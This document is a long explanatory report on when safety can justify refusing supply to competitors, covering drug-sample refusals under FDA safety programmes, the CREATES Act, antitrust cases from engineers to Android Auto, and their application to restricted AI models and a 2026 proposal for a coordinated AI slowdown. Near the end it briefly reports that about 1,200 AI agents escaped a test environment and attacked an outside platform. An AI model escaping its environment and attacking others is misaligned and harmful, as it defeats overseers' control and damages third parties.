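The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes drug safety programmes in *Generic Drug Development* (2019). The FDA can require doctors to have special training, limit dispensing to certified pharmacies or hospitals, or require every patient to join a register. In March 2019, 51 of the 74 active programmes included such conditions, and 35 required the company to check that a pharmacy or clinic was certified before supplying it.

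### How a refusal keeps a generic off the market

A generic company doesn't have to repeat the brand company's clinical trials. It has to show bioequivalence, which means that its copy delivers the same amount of the active ingredient in the same time. Volunteers usually take both versions on different occasions, and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches their blood. The FDA normally wants to see that

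0.80 ≤ (average exposure from the generic) / (average exposure from the brand drug) ≤ 1.25

with the statistical margin of error also inside those limits. Without samples of the brand drug, a company has nothing to put in the denominator, however good its copy is.

A generic company can buy samples of most drugs from a wholesaler. Under a restrictive safety programme, wholesalers may not stock the drug and certified pharmacies may supply only registered patients, so the generic company has to ask the brand company for samples. If the brand company refuses, the generic company cannot run the study it needs to apply for FDA approval.

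This happened with Tracleer, a drug for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Government Employees Health Association v. Actelion Pharmaceuticals Ltd* (2024) sets out the history. Generic companies began asking for samples in June 2010, more than five years before the patent was due to expire. They offered to pay the market price and follow the safety programme's limits, but the manufacturer, Actelion, refused. In 2012 Actelion asked a court to declare that it didn't have to supply them. The generic companies countersued under antitrust law, and Actelion settled by agreeing to sell to some of them. Generic versions reached the market in 2019, more than three years after the patent expired.

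Health plans that had paid for Tracleer also sued, arguing that Actelion's safety reason was a pretext. They had some good evidence. In an internal presentation, Actelion set a goal of extending its exclusivity and listed regulatory requirements among the means. In an email to one generic company, it wrote that its right to refuse was "not premised on the existence of the Tracleer REMS". It had also given samples to academic researchers without requiring them to follow the programme.

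The most telling part of this evidence is that the academics received the same drug with fewer safeguards than the generic companies had offered. The obvious difference is that the academics weren't going to compete with Actelion. However, Actelion's expert pointed out that the programme made no exception for equivalence tests, so a cautious company might have feared breaking the programme's terms. The court left the question to a jury, but the case settled before a jury heard it. Scarcella (2026) reports in *Johnson & Johnson units to pay $65 million to settle Tracleer antitrust* that Actelion and a sister company settled in March 2026 and denied any wrongdoing. A judge gave final approval in July, according to MLex's *Actelion settlement in US antitrust case over Tracleer gets final nod* (2026).

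### When Celgene's refusal became hard to defend

The generic company Mylan sued Celgene in April 2014 over access to samples of Thalomid and Revlimid. *Another REMS Antitrust Lawsuit* (Karst, 2014) summarises Mylan's complaint, which alleged that Celgene kept refusing to supply the samples even after the FDA had accepted Mylan's safety plans for testing. Celgene asked the court to dismiss the case, and that December Judge Esther Salas let part of it continue. Carlson Caspers' *A Duty to Deal* explains her reasoning that a company generally has no duty to sell to a competitor, but may have one if no normal business purpose justifies the refusal.

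Three years later the judge indicated that Celgene could probably be liable for refusals made after Mylan's test plans were approved, but not for earlier ones (Wichert, 2017, *Partial Win Likely For Celgene In Mylan Antitrust Suit*). In 2018 she allowed the claims about the later refusals to go to trial.

That is a sensible place to draw the line. Before the approval, Celgene had only Mylan's word that it would safely handle thalidomide, which causes birth defects. Afterwards, the agency responsible for the safety programme had checked Mylan's precautions and found them good enough. The drug was as dangerous as before, but that no longer explained why Mylan couldn't have it.

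Celgene settled before the trial. Fierce Pharma's *Wiping its slate ahead of BMS buy, Celgene to pay $117M* reports that Celgene paid Mylan $62 million and another $55 million to end a class action. Bristol Myers Squibb was about to buy Celgene, which gave Celgene another reason to settle, so the settlement doesn't prove that Mylan was right.

Other plaintiffs had less success under antitrust law. In June 2024 Judge Salas dismissed a case by insurers and others, partly because they had not shown that Celgene had monopoly power, as Bloomberg Law's *Celgene Escapes Revlimid, Thalomid Antitrust Lawsuit, for Now* (2024) reports. They amended their claims, and Celgene asked her to dismiss those too.

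Celgene's refusal to supply samples was also only one of the obstacles to a generic Revlimid, since a company with samples in 2014 would still have faced Celgene's patents. In a lawsuit filed in May 2026, the health insurer Centene (2026) mainly blames those patents and Celgene's settlements with generic companies. Some of the patents covered methods of distributing a drug under a safety programme, so a competitor that wanted to copy Celgene's precautions might first have had to overcome a patent. *Revlimid Antitrust*, by Hagens Berman, a law firm suing Celgene, says that generic sales began in March 2022 but that the settlements capped their volume until 2026.

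### Why the 2007 ban was not enough

Congress had foreseen some of this. The law that created the safety programmes also forbids a brand company to use the programmes' strictest conditions to "block or delay approval" of a generic application. But a company that withheld samples could argue that it hadn't blocked approval of an application, because its rival had been unable to make one. The ban also didn't require anyone to sell samples, and it set no price or deadline for a sale.

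In 2014 the FDA explained how a generic company could have its test plans reviewed. If the precautions in the plans matched those of the safety programme, the FDA would tell the brand company by letter that supplying samples wouldn't break the programme's rules. Three of the five brand companies that GAO interviewed said the letters answered their safety concerns. But three of the four generic companies said the letters were no use, because brand companies could still refuse to supply samples. A group representing generic companies complained that brand companies had started to demand a letter as another condition for supplying samples.

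In May 2018 the FDA published a list of drugs that generic companies said they couldn't get samples of. Pink Sheet's *REMS Abuse Website* counts 164 inquiries about 52 drugs. According to RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation, 31 were about Celgene and 26 about Actelion, together more than a third of the total. The FDA hadn't investigated the complaints, and some generic companies may have gone to the agency without first asking the brand company for samples. Four months later, Pink Sheet reported that the head of the generic industry's trade association had seen no evidence that the list had changed anyone's behaviour.

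Just under half of the drugs on the list had a safety programme that affected distribution. The makers of the rest could restrict supply by other means, such as selling only through a few specialty pharmacies. Martin Shkreli's company used exclusive supply agreements to keep generic companies from getting enough Daraprim to test, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding that he was liable for monopolisation. A safety programme therefore gave companies a convenient reason to refuse samples, but they could restrict supply without one. The 2007 ban did not cover drugs that had no such programme.

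The Federal Trade Commission could enforce antitrust law, but it would have had to prove something like monopolisation each time. By October 2019 it had filed briefs in two lawsuits over samples but had brought no case of its own.

### What the CREATES Act requires

In December 2019 Congress passed the Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples (CREATES) Act, which gives a generic company the right to buy samples and to sue if it doesn't get them. The main time limits in the U.S. Code depend on whether the drug has a safety programme with strict conditions on its use.

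| Step | Drug with strict safety conditions | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | Required; the FDA has 120 days to respond | Not required |
| Delivery of samples | Within 31 days of the request or the authorisation, whichever the seller receives later | Within 31 days of the request |
| Offer that protects the seller from a lawsuit | Within 20 days of the request; the buyer has 10 days to accept | Within 14 days of the request; the buyer has 7 days to accept |

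To get an authorisation for tests on people, the generic company must show that its protections are comparable to those in the brand drug's safety programme. For laboratory work, it must accept any conditions the FDA considers necessary. The authorisation states that the sale won't violate the programme, which removes the excuse Actelion and others had given.

The brand company must then sell as much of the drug as the generic company needs for testing, without added conditions and at a non-discriminatory price no higher than the wholesale list price. If the brand company doesn't deliver, the generic company can sue without proving that the brand company is a monopolist or acted in bad faith. The court must order the sale and award legal costs, and it can order the sale before deciding the rest of the case.

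If the seller had no legitimate business reason for the delay, the court must also award enough money to deter it from refusing again, up to the seller's entire revenue from the drug during the delay. For a drug that brings in $1 billion a year, a six-month delay could cost the seller up to $500 million, compared with the $62 million Mylan got after five years of litigation.

A brand company has a defence if it no longer makes or sells the drug and has no stock, or if the buyer could have got enough from distributors on whom the company had placed no restrictions. The right doesn't normally apply during an official drug shortage, but that exception ends after six months. The brand company isn't liable for harm caused by a generic company's careless handling of the samples.

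The liability rule addresses the reasonable fear of being forced to supply a dangerous drug to a stranger. *Don't sell out safety*, a 2016 article, had attacked an earlier bill for giving the FDA only 60 days to review a sale and authorising the sale automatically if the agency missed the deadline. The CREATES Act allows 120 days and omits the automatic authorisation, so a late decision delays the generic company instead of letting an unchecked buyer get the drug.

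### What is known of its effects

The FDA has issued 60 authorisations since the Act passed and denied two requests, according to Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*. In nearly every case it has decided, the FDA found that the generic company could handle the drug safely, which is some evidence against the idea that generic companies as a group were too careless to trust with samples.

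The number of authorisations doesn't show how many companies then got their samples, or how many new generics reached patients. The FDA also took down its list of complaints, which makes it harder for outsiders to see whether refusals have become rarer. FDA's *Access to Product Samples* explains that the list had served its purpose, since the Act directs requests to the brand companies and disputes to the courts.

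The cost of the earlier refusals is also uncertain. GAO found that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent at least $11.8 billion in 2017 on brand and other reference drugs with safety programmes. This figure comes from public spending data, which do not subtract the rebates that manufacturers pay on Medicare drugs. It also covers all spending on these drugs, including those still under patent, those that already had generics and those whose makers had never refused anyone.

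An estimate of the harm must compare what people paid with what they would have paid if the generic had arrived on time. GAO cites average generic prices 75 to 90% below the brand's. If patients and insurers spend $100 million a year on a drug and everyone would have switched, a year's delay costs them $75 million to $90 million. It is harder to determine how much of a delay came from refused samples and how much from patents, failed tests or slow paperwork. The two sides in the Tracleer case disagreed about this, so their $65 million settlement is a compromise that doesn't measure the harm.

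### Could a security firm have the same right?

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already looks a little like the first half of this system, because its conditions are public. But Anthropic judges the applications itself, and a firm it rejects has no public body to appeal to.

Under an AI version of the CREATES Act, the firm could take its safety plan to a public body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the plan, the firm would describe which employees could use the model, how it checks that its clients have authorised an attack, and how it stores any attack code. If the precautions were comparable to those of existing partners, Anthropic would have to supply the model at the price those partners pay or defend its refusal in court. The firm wouldn't have to prove a conspiracy or guess at Anthropic's motives. Anthropic could still cite a shortage of computing capacity,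 but only for a limited time.

Checking the firm's safeguards would be harder than checking Mylan's. A study plan states in advance how much of the drug a company needs and who will take it, but a penetration tester asks a model for different things every day. One dishonest employee or stolen password could give criminals access to the model, and they could use it to harm thousands of people outside the firm. The FDA could also compare Mylan's plans with a written safety programme, whereas nobody has published the precautions that Glasswing's partners take.

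Celgene couldn't watch what happened to capsules after it sold them, but Anthropic can record how a customer uses Mythos and cut off access within minutes. An AI law should therefore drop the rule against extra conditions and let the developer monitor a new customer as closely as it monitors its partners. It would also need a different liability rule, because a developer that could never be liable for what such a customer did would have less reason to watch for trouble.

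Speed is another problem, because the FDA's 120 days and the seller's 31 add up to about five months. That is tolerable for a drug that will sell for decades, but it is about as long as open-weight models have trailed closed ones on cyber skills. A right of access that took that long to exercise would be worth little to a security firm, but a public body that had to decide in two weeks would make more mistakes.

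A rival AI laboratory would have a weaker claim to access than a security firm. Congress wants generic companies to copy drugs, but only after patents and other legal protections have given the inventor years to earn back the cost. A laboratory with a right to use a competitor's new model could begin distilling it within weeks of its release. The right could be limited to defensive work on the laboratory's own systems, done through the developer's servers without access to the weights. Even then, the developer would have to distinguish ordinary security work from attempts to copy the model, and the laboratory would have to let a competitor see its queries.

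## Chiropractors, engineers and app stores: safety as a defence in competition law

The CREATES Act spared generic drug companies from arguing over whether a danger excused a brand company's refusal to supply them. Most industries have no such law, so judges have to decide when safety excuses shutting out a competitor. American courts reject the argument that competition itself is too dangerous, though they have sometimes considered narrower safety arguments. European courts accept safety as a defence in principle, but the firm relying on it must prove it.

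### Engineers who would not quote a price

In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers adopted an ethical rule against competitive bidding. Clients had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing the fee. If a client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer was supposed to withdraw.

The federal government sued in 1972. The society answered that careful design takes a lot of testing and calculation, so engineers forced to compete on price would be tempted to do inferior work that could endanger the public. The argument had some merit. Engineers' fees made up about 5% of construction costs, but their work determined at least half of those costs, so a client who saved on the fee could easily lose more on construction.

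The trial judge ruled against the society without deciding whether bidding had ever led to unsafe engineering. The U.S. Supreme Court majority held in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that he didn't need to. The society's ban on bidding could protect quality only by keeping prices up, so by defending it on that ground the society confirmed that it restricted competition. The Court called the defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better goods, including safer ones, and anyone who wanted an exception had to ask Congress. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if badly made, so an exception for every dangerous product would have left little of the Act.

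The ruling still allowed more limited precautions. A client could decide that quality mattered more than price, and an engineer acting alone could refuse to name a fee before understanding the job. The society could also ask the trial court to let it adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Until 1968 it had let members bid abroad where local law or custom required it, which suggested that a total ban was unnecessary. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was illegal but didn't want to condemn every professional rule that reduces competition.

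A footnote in the judgment is more useful to an AI developer. According to the footnote, courts have allowed sellers to restrict the marketing of their own products for safety, provided the restriction doesn't harm competition. In its example, *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), a maker of hair products barred wholesalers from selling its professional products to the general public. A developer that vets its own customers is in a similar position, but it could not rely on the footnote if its vetting harmed competition.

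If several laboratories agreed among themselves to hold back, their case would be more like the engineers'. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) polled antitrust experts about such agreements, and one thought the engineers' case arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all.

### The doctors' boycott

In 1963 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, set up a Committee on Quackery. The committee worked to eliminate chiropractic, which treats back pain and other complaints mainly by manipulating the spine. Three years later the AMA declared chiropractic an unscientific cult. The AMA's ethical rules barred doctors from associating professionally with "unscientific practitioners", so doctors could no longer refer patients to chiropractors, accept patients from them, take X-rays for them or teach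 at their colleges. In 1973, at the AMA's urging, the body that accredited hospitals adopted the same prohibition.

Chester Wilk and other chiropractors sued in 1976. A jury sided with the doctors, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ordered a new trial in 1983. Judge Susan Getzendanner heard the case without a jury and found the boycott illegal. The Seventh Circuit upheld her decision in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (Manion, 1990).

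In 1983 the appeals court had declined to treat the boycott as illegal per se, because a rule of medical ethics about scientific method raised questions too new and delicate for that approach. It had also created a "patient care defence". Under this defence, if the chiropractors showed that the boycott restricted competition, the AMA could still win by proving four things.

| What the AMA had to prove | What Judge Getzendanner found | Proved? |
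|---|---|---|
| It was genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of its members' patients | She had doubts, but the AMA had also attacked other unscientific treatments, such as the cancer remedy Krebiozen | Yes |
| The concern was objectively reasonable | The committee had evidence that chiropractic worked for some problems and did not have an open mind about it | No |
| The concern was the dominant motive | It was, although the AMA also had economic motives | Yes |
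| Nothing less restrictive of competition would have met the concern adequately | The AMA offered no evidence about alternatives, such as educating the public | No |

The AMA therefore lost even though it had won on both questions about its state of mind. It won on those questions despite an internal memo that described its goal as containing and ultimately eliminating chiropractic. The memo also suggested that the AMA had done some of its other work to weaken the argument that its campaign was "simply one of economics".

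On the second part of the defence, the judges asked what evidence the committee had and how it had treated that evidence. They did not decide whether chiropractic was scientific, and Judge Manion wrote that neither court was equipped to do so. The committee had plenty of material supporting the view that all chiropractic was unscientific. It also had evidence that chiropractors did better than doctors at treating some conditions, such as back injuries, and it knew that some doctors agreed. The AMA's own evidence suggested that its concern had at some point stopped being a reasonable basis for boycotting the whole profession. A restriction that was reasonable at first can therefore become unlawful as evidence builds up, even if its terms stay the same.

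The AMA objected that the judge had tested the wrong belief. It argued that it only had to show that caring about scientific medicine was reasonable, which hardly anyone would dispute. Judge Manion answered that the concern had to justify this particular boycott. Otherwise almost any restriction could pass, since most have a respectable general worry behind them.

The AMA also failed to show that it had needed a boycott. Judge Getzendanner, quoted on the online reference site Bionity, observed that medical societies had already changed Americans' health habits through public relations. Nobody had shown that a similar campaign about chiropractic would have worked less well than the boycott. The AMA replied that its rule had barely raised chiropractors' costs, but the judge had found otherwise, and the reply didn't address whether a campaign would have been enough. Chiropractors had to buy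 their own X-ray machines because they could not use the ones in hospitals. They also earned less than podiatrists and optometrists, and their incomes jumped between 1978 and 1980, while the AMA was relaxing the boycott.

The AMA also made an argument that didn't depend on its motives. It said patients can't easily judge the quality of medical care, so doctors helped them by refusing to work with unscientific practitioners. Judge Manion found this "not unpersuasive in the abstract". But the AMA's economist had done no studies and read none, and he testified that nobody could measure the benefit, so the judges rejected his theory as speculative.

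The AMA had dropped the rule in 1980, ten years before the appeal ended. Judge Getzendanner still ordered the AMA to publicise her ruling, because many doctors didn't know they could now work with chiropractors.

### Few courts have followed

Between the two Wilk appeals, the Supreme Court cast doubt on the patient care defence in three cases. In *Jefferson Parish* (1984), it said that the legality of a hospital's exclusive contract with a group of anaesthetists did not depend on whether the hospital had signed it to improve patient care. In *Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers would use them to refuse necessary treatment. The Court rejected this argument, as it had rejected the engineers'. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), it said that doctors who wanted their reviews of one another's work protected from competition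 law should ask Congress.

Judge Manion accepted that these decisions might undermine the defence, but he didn't have to decide because the AMA had failed to prove the defence. Other courts have made little use of it. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court said it had regularly refused to excuse restraints of trade merely because they served important social aims. Chiropractors remember *Wilk* mainly as the case that made the boycott illegal. When Congress considered a bill on antitrust and health professionals, chiropractors proposed a clause to keep one health profession from boycotting another. The Antitrust Coalition for Consumer Choice in Health Care's *Comments on Proposed "Wilk Amendment" to H.R. 1304* notes that the chiropractors named the clause after the case.

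An AI company would therefore be unwise to rely on the defence in an American court. Even if a court allowed it, the company would have to prove all four parts, and the AMA failed on the two that depended most on evidence.

### A reason, a hearing and an impartial judge

Courts can also ask how a group made its decision. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to the firms of Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas. It gave him no warning and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). Federal law required the exchange to police its members, so it could sometimes lawfully take action that would otherwise have been an illegal boycott. But that duty did not require it to deny Silver notice, reasons and a chance to respond. The Court thought that requiring the exchange to explain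 its decisions would make anticompetitive ones harder to hide and give later courts something to review.

In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, where the purchasing cooperative had also expelled its member without a hearing, the Supreme Court limited the rule in *Silver* to bodies with a legal duty to regulate themselves. For an ordinary group of companies, failing to hold a hearing doesn't by itself break antitrust law, nor does holding one make an illegal boycott legal. A security firm left out of Glasswing therefore couldn't win an antitrust case merely by showing that nobody had explained the decision. If it could prove the agreement among partners that Singh suspects, the lack of an explanation would help show that safety was not the real reason for leaving it out.

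*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned who makes the decision. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauty salons and kiosks began whitening teeth at lower prices, dentists complained, mostly about the prices and rarely about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, which drove non-dentists out of teeth whitening in the state.

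The board argued that it was exempt from antitrust law because it was a state agency. The Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the profession it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The FTC had already rejected the board's safety argument, because considerable evidence suggested that non-dentists could whiten teeth safely. The Supreme Court's rule would have mattered even if whitening had been dangerous, because dentists who lose business to kiosks are poorly placed to judge the danger. A state that let established security firms decide which newcomers could use AI to test software would face the same problem.

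### Why security helped Apple

Apple successfully used security as a defence in *Epic Games v. Apple*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2023. Apple let iPhone owners install apps only from its own store, where it checked each app and took a commission of up to 30% on digital purchases. Epic, the maker of Fortnite, wanted to run a competing store on the iPhone and use its own payment system. The trial judge found that Apple's rules did some harm to competition but also made iPhones more secure, partly because human reviewers could catch frauds that automated checks missed.

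The appeals court accepted security as a benefit to competition. Some customers choose an iPhone because Apple controls what they can install, while others prefer the more open phones that run Google's Android. The engineers had argued for less competition, but Apple could argue that its restrictions helped the iPhone compete with Android.

Epic then had to show that Apple could get the same benefits in a less restrictive way. It pointed to Apple's Mac computers, which let owners install software from outside Apple's store after Apple has scanned it. The court found that Epic hadn't shown that a similar system would protect iPhones almost as well without costing Apple much more, or explained how Apple would be paid for the use of its technology. Good evidence about alternatives was lacking both here and in *Wilk*, and in each case the side with the burden of proof lost. In *Wilk* that was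 the AMA, which had to prove that nothing less restrictive would work.

Although Apple succeeded, judges did not believe everything it said about safety. In 2021 the trial judge also ordered Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. In 2025 she found that Apple had defied that order, partly by showing customers a warning screen designed to scare them away from outside payment links. She relied in part on employees' messages about how to make the screen more alarming.

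Apple's argument doesn't work as well for dangerous AI. An iPhone's security mostly benefits the person who buys it, so it can help Apple win customers. A restriction on an AI model may protect a hospital that has never bought anything from the developer. That protection may be very valuable, but it's much harder to describe as a way of competing. Safety might still attract customers who don't want to be associated with a model that criminals use, or spare the developer from lawsuits. But a court that counts only benefits to competition would probably give the developer too little credit for preventing harm to strangers.

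### Nails that Hilti called unsafe

European law accepts public safety as a defence even if protecting the public doesn't help a firm compete. But a dominant firm generally can't appoint itself inspector of its competitors' products. Hilti sold nail guns and the cartridge strips that power them, and other companies sold nails that fitted its guns. Hilti required customers who bought its cartridges to buy its nails too, and refused to supply cartridges to dealers who might pass them on to competing nail makers. It argued that the competitors' nails were substandard and dangerous.

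A nail that breaks as it leaves the gun could injure someone, so Hilti's claim wasn't obviously absurd. But Quimbee's *Eurofix-Bauco v. Hilti* points out that Hilti had not warned customers about the nails, written to the competitor that complained, or reported its worries to any regulator. A company that believed builders were in danger would surely have done at least one of these.

In *Eurofix-Bauco v. Hilti* (1987), the European Commission found that Hilti had abused its dominant position. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Jacobs* (1993) records a fine of 6 million ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro. The court rejected Hilti's appeal in 1991, according to a summary published by BAILII, a free law library. It held that Hilti could use product liability and advertising laws if competitors' nails were dangerous or misleadingly advertised, but could not use the alleged danger to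 justify driving those nails off the market.

The court did not have to decide whether the nails were safe, because public authorities already had the power to deal with unsafe ones. That reasoning is weaker where no such authority exists. In April 2026, Anthropic could not have asked a regulator to decide which security firms should have Mythos. Anthropic was also deciding who could use its own model, whereas Hilti was trying to exclude other companies' nails. If Anthropic were dominant and refused to supply a security firm because it thought the firm's scanning product was unsafe, its conduct would be closer to Hilti's.

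### A charging app on a car screen

Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's built-in screen, raised a similar problem. In September 2018 the Italian company Enel X asked Google to make the system work with JuicePass, Enel X's app for finding and booking electric-car charging stations. Google first said that it had templates, the standard designs that let an app appear on the screen, only for media and messaging apps. When Enel X insisted, Google cited security and the cost of developing a new template, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). Google published a template in October 2020, about two years after the request and 20 months after Enel X complained to the Italian competition authority.

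The authority fined Google more than €102 million. Google appealed, and an Italian court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the law required. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) explains that Google's refusal could be an abuse even though Enel X could do business without Android Auto, because Google had built the system for other companies to use and being on it made an app more attractive. Charging apps had kept growing without Android Auto, but the refusal could still be an abuse if it could hold back competition.

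Google could justify its refusal if no suitable template existed and creating one would compromise the system's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible for other reasons. Otherwise, it had to develop a template within a reasonable time and could charge an appropriate price. Italy's administrative appeal court later upheld the authority's decision, according to Conventus Law.

Google's 2020 template suggests that the security problem could be solved, although it doesn't show that Google could have solved it safely in 2018. The Court's approach handles this uncertainty well, because a developer can take the time it needs but must start work on a safe form of access. Anthropic's scanning service, which gave customers Mythos's results without letting them instruct the model, is the kind of solution such a rule would encourage.

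### What the Commission wants firms to prove

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, bring these cases together and set out how the Commission intends to judge dominant firms that exclude competitors. They don't bind the courts. A firm whose conduct distorts competition can defend it as objectively justified, either because the conduct was necessary for a legitimate aim or because it produces efficiencies that benefit consumers and at least offset the harm. The firm has to prove the defence, since it usually has the evidence.

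Legitimate aims include protecting the security of the firm's own services, product safety, network safety and public health. Vague or theoretical claims aren't enough, and neither is the firm's own commercial interest. Even a legitimate aim fails as a defence if a less restrictive measure would achieve it. The European Commission also cites a case in which the drug company AstraZeneca defended its conduct by pointing to its duty to monitor side effects. The court rejected this explanation, partly because no internal document supported it and partly because the company had behaved differently in different countries.

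The Guidelines say that a public-interest aim can count as genuine and objectively defined if it comes from legislation, official guidance or an impartial standards process. A developer that cited only its own safety policy might therefore be in a weaker position than one that cited the EU's code of practice for AI models. This approach is a reasonable protection against pretext, but it disadvantages a company that discovers a danger before anyone has written a rule about it.

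An excluded firm's chance of winning also depends on why the developer built the model. If a dominant firm developed a product solely for its own use, a competitor normally has to show that the product is indispensable and that refusing access could eliminate all effective competition from that competitor. The claim normally fails if there is a substitute, even an inferior one. The competitor does not have to prove indispensability or this effect on competition if the dominant firm built the product for others to use and then restricted access. The Commission's examples of conduct that may be abusive include failing to set fair and transparent terms and failing to answer requests in time.

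Anthropic sells access to Mythos, so the second, easier test would probably apply if the company were dominant. Its lack of published criteria in April would then count against it. A laboratory that kept its best model only for its own staff would be better protected, although it would exclude more people. That difference makes sense for a railway or a patent, because it preserves the incentive to invest. In AI, it could discourage a developer from giving outsiders any access.

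The law firm Freshfields argues that the Guidelines focus on the parts of the case law that make enforcement easier, and so are not a neutral summary. But much of their guidance on safety comes directly from *Hilti* and the Android Auto judgment.

### What judges can weigh, and what they can't

Judges are good at catching companies whose conduct doesn't match their safety claims. Hilti warned nobody about the nails, and Actelion gave academics its drug with fewer precautions than its competitors had offered to take. A judge can see such inconsistencies without knowing how dangerous the product is. Judges can also check whether a restriction fits the danger the company describes. A ban on bidding that applied to both garden walls and suspension bridges was plainly too broad, whatever the risks of cheap engineering. And judges can tell whether an excluded firm was given reasons and got an answer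 from someone who wasn't its competitor.

They are much worse at deciding how large an uncertain catastrophe must be to excuse a restriction. Suppose a restriction costs customers $200 million a year and might prevent a cyberattack that would do $100 billion of damage. It is worth having if it reduces the yearly chance of the attack by more than

$200 million / $100 billion = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

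The developer's expert might estimate a reduction of one percentage point, and the excluded firm's expert 0.01 percentage points. If no such attack has ever happened, neither expert can support the estimate with past cases. A judge who followed *Wilk* would reject the developer's estimate as speculative, just as the judges rejected the AMA's economist, and might be wrong to do so. But if the judge accepted such estimates freely, a developer could win by imagining a larger disaster. For an attack that would do $10 trillion of damage, a reduction of only 0.002 percentage points would be enough.

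The Supreme Court advised the engineers to take this kind of argument to Congress, which makes more sense for frontier AI than it did for bridges. Legislators can decide how much to give up for protection against a disaster that may never come, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. A judge could then check whether a company had stayed within the limits Congress set.

Courts are also slow. Wilk sued in 1976, and the Seventh Circuit did not reject the AMA's appeal until 1990. The EU court ruled more than six years after Enel X's first request. By comparison, Glasswing's partners had Mythos largely to themselves for about six months. A judge can order access before a case ends, but usually with even less evidence about the danger.

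## The 2026 request for an antitrust exemption to slow AI together

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that competition was making AI unsafe and urged the leading laboratories to slow down together until safety work caught up. He took his argument to the government first. The Supreme Court had earlier told engineers to go to Congress with a similar argument, that competing on price would make buildings unsafe.

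*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, summarises his reasons. Laboratories were using AI to build more capable AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which shortened the time between generations of models. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had also escaped a test environment in July, and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What Amodei asked for

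His plan had three steps. First, each laboratory would let independent evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Second, laboratories in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer trained it further or released it. The laboratories might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, governments would extend the limits to other countries, including China, and verify compliance.

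Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination among laboratories would be "legally challenging". He wanted the government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That is a much larger request, because a waiver for conversations would not necessarily protect the agreements that came out of them.

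Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed "variations" of the proposal (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", without saying which limits he would accept. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down.

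A joint slowdown would work differently from Anthropic's restriction on Mythos. Anthropic gave Mythos to some organisations, and a security firm it turned away could apply to OpenAI. If every leading laboratory agreed to build nothing stronger, no trusted partner would get a head start, but customers would have no other laboratory to turn to. American law also treats the two differently, because an agreement among competitors can break section 1 of the Sherman Act even if none of them is dominant.

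### Why a laboratory might need its rivals to slow down too

Suppose two equally good laboratories must each decide whether to spend six extra months on safety before releasing a model. The invented figures below show one laboratory's profit, minus its expected losses from accidents.

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 8 | 1 |
| It races | 11 | 5 |

Each laboratory earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and earn 5. Each would earn 8 if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone.

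Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls this danger a race to the bottom on safety. He argues that laboratories could reduce it by testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter them even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that a cautious company may abandon a project merely because it thinks enforcers might act.

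Lehane's account suggests that the laboratories discussed ordinary safety work despite legal doubt, but that doubt may well have stopped them from discussing a slowdown. By June, Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent one.

Laboratories have also slowed down alone, at least for a while. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its next model's security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes the announcement. These pauses show that a leading laboratory can withstand a delay of several weeks, but not that it could withstand a year's delay while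 its rivals kept going.

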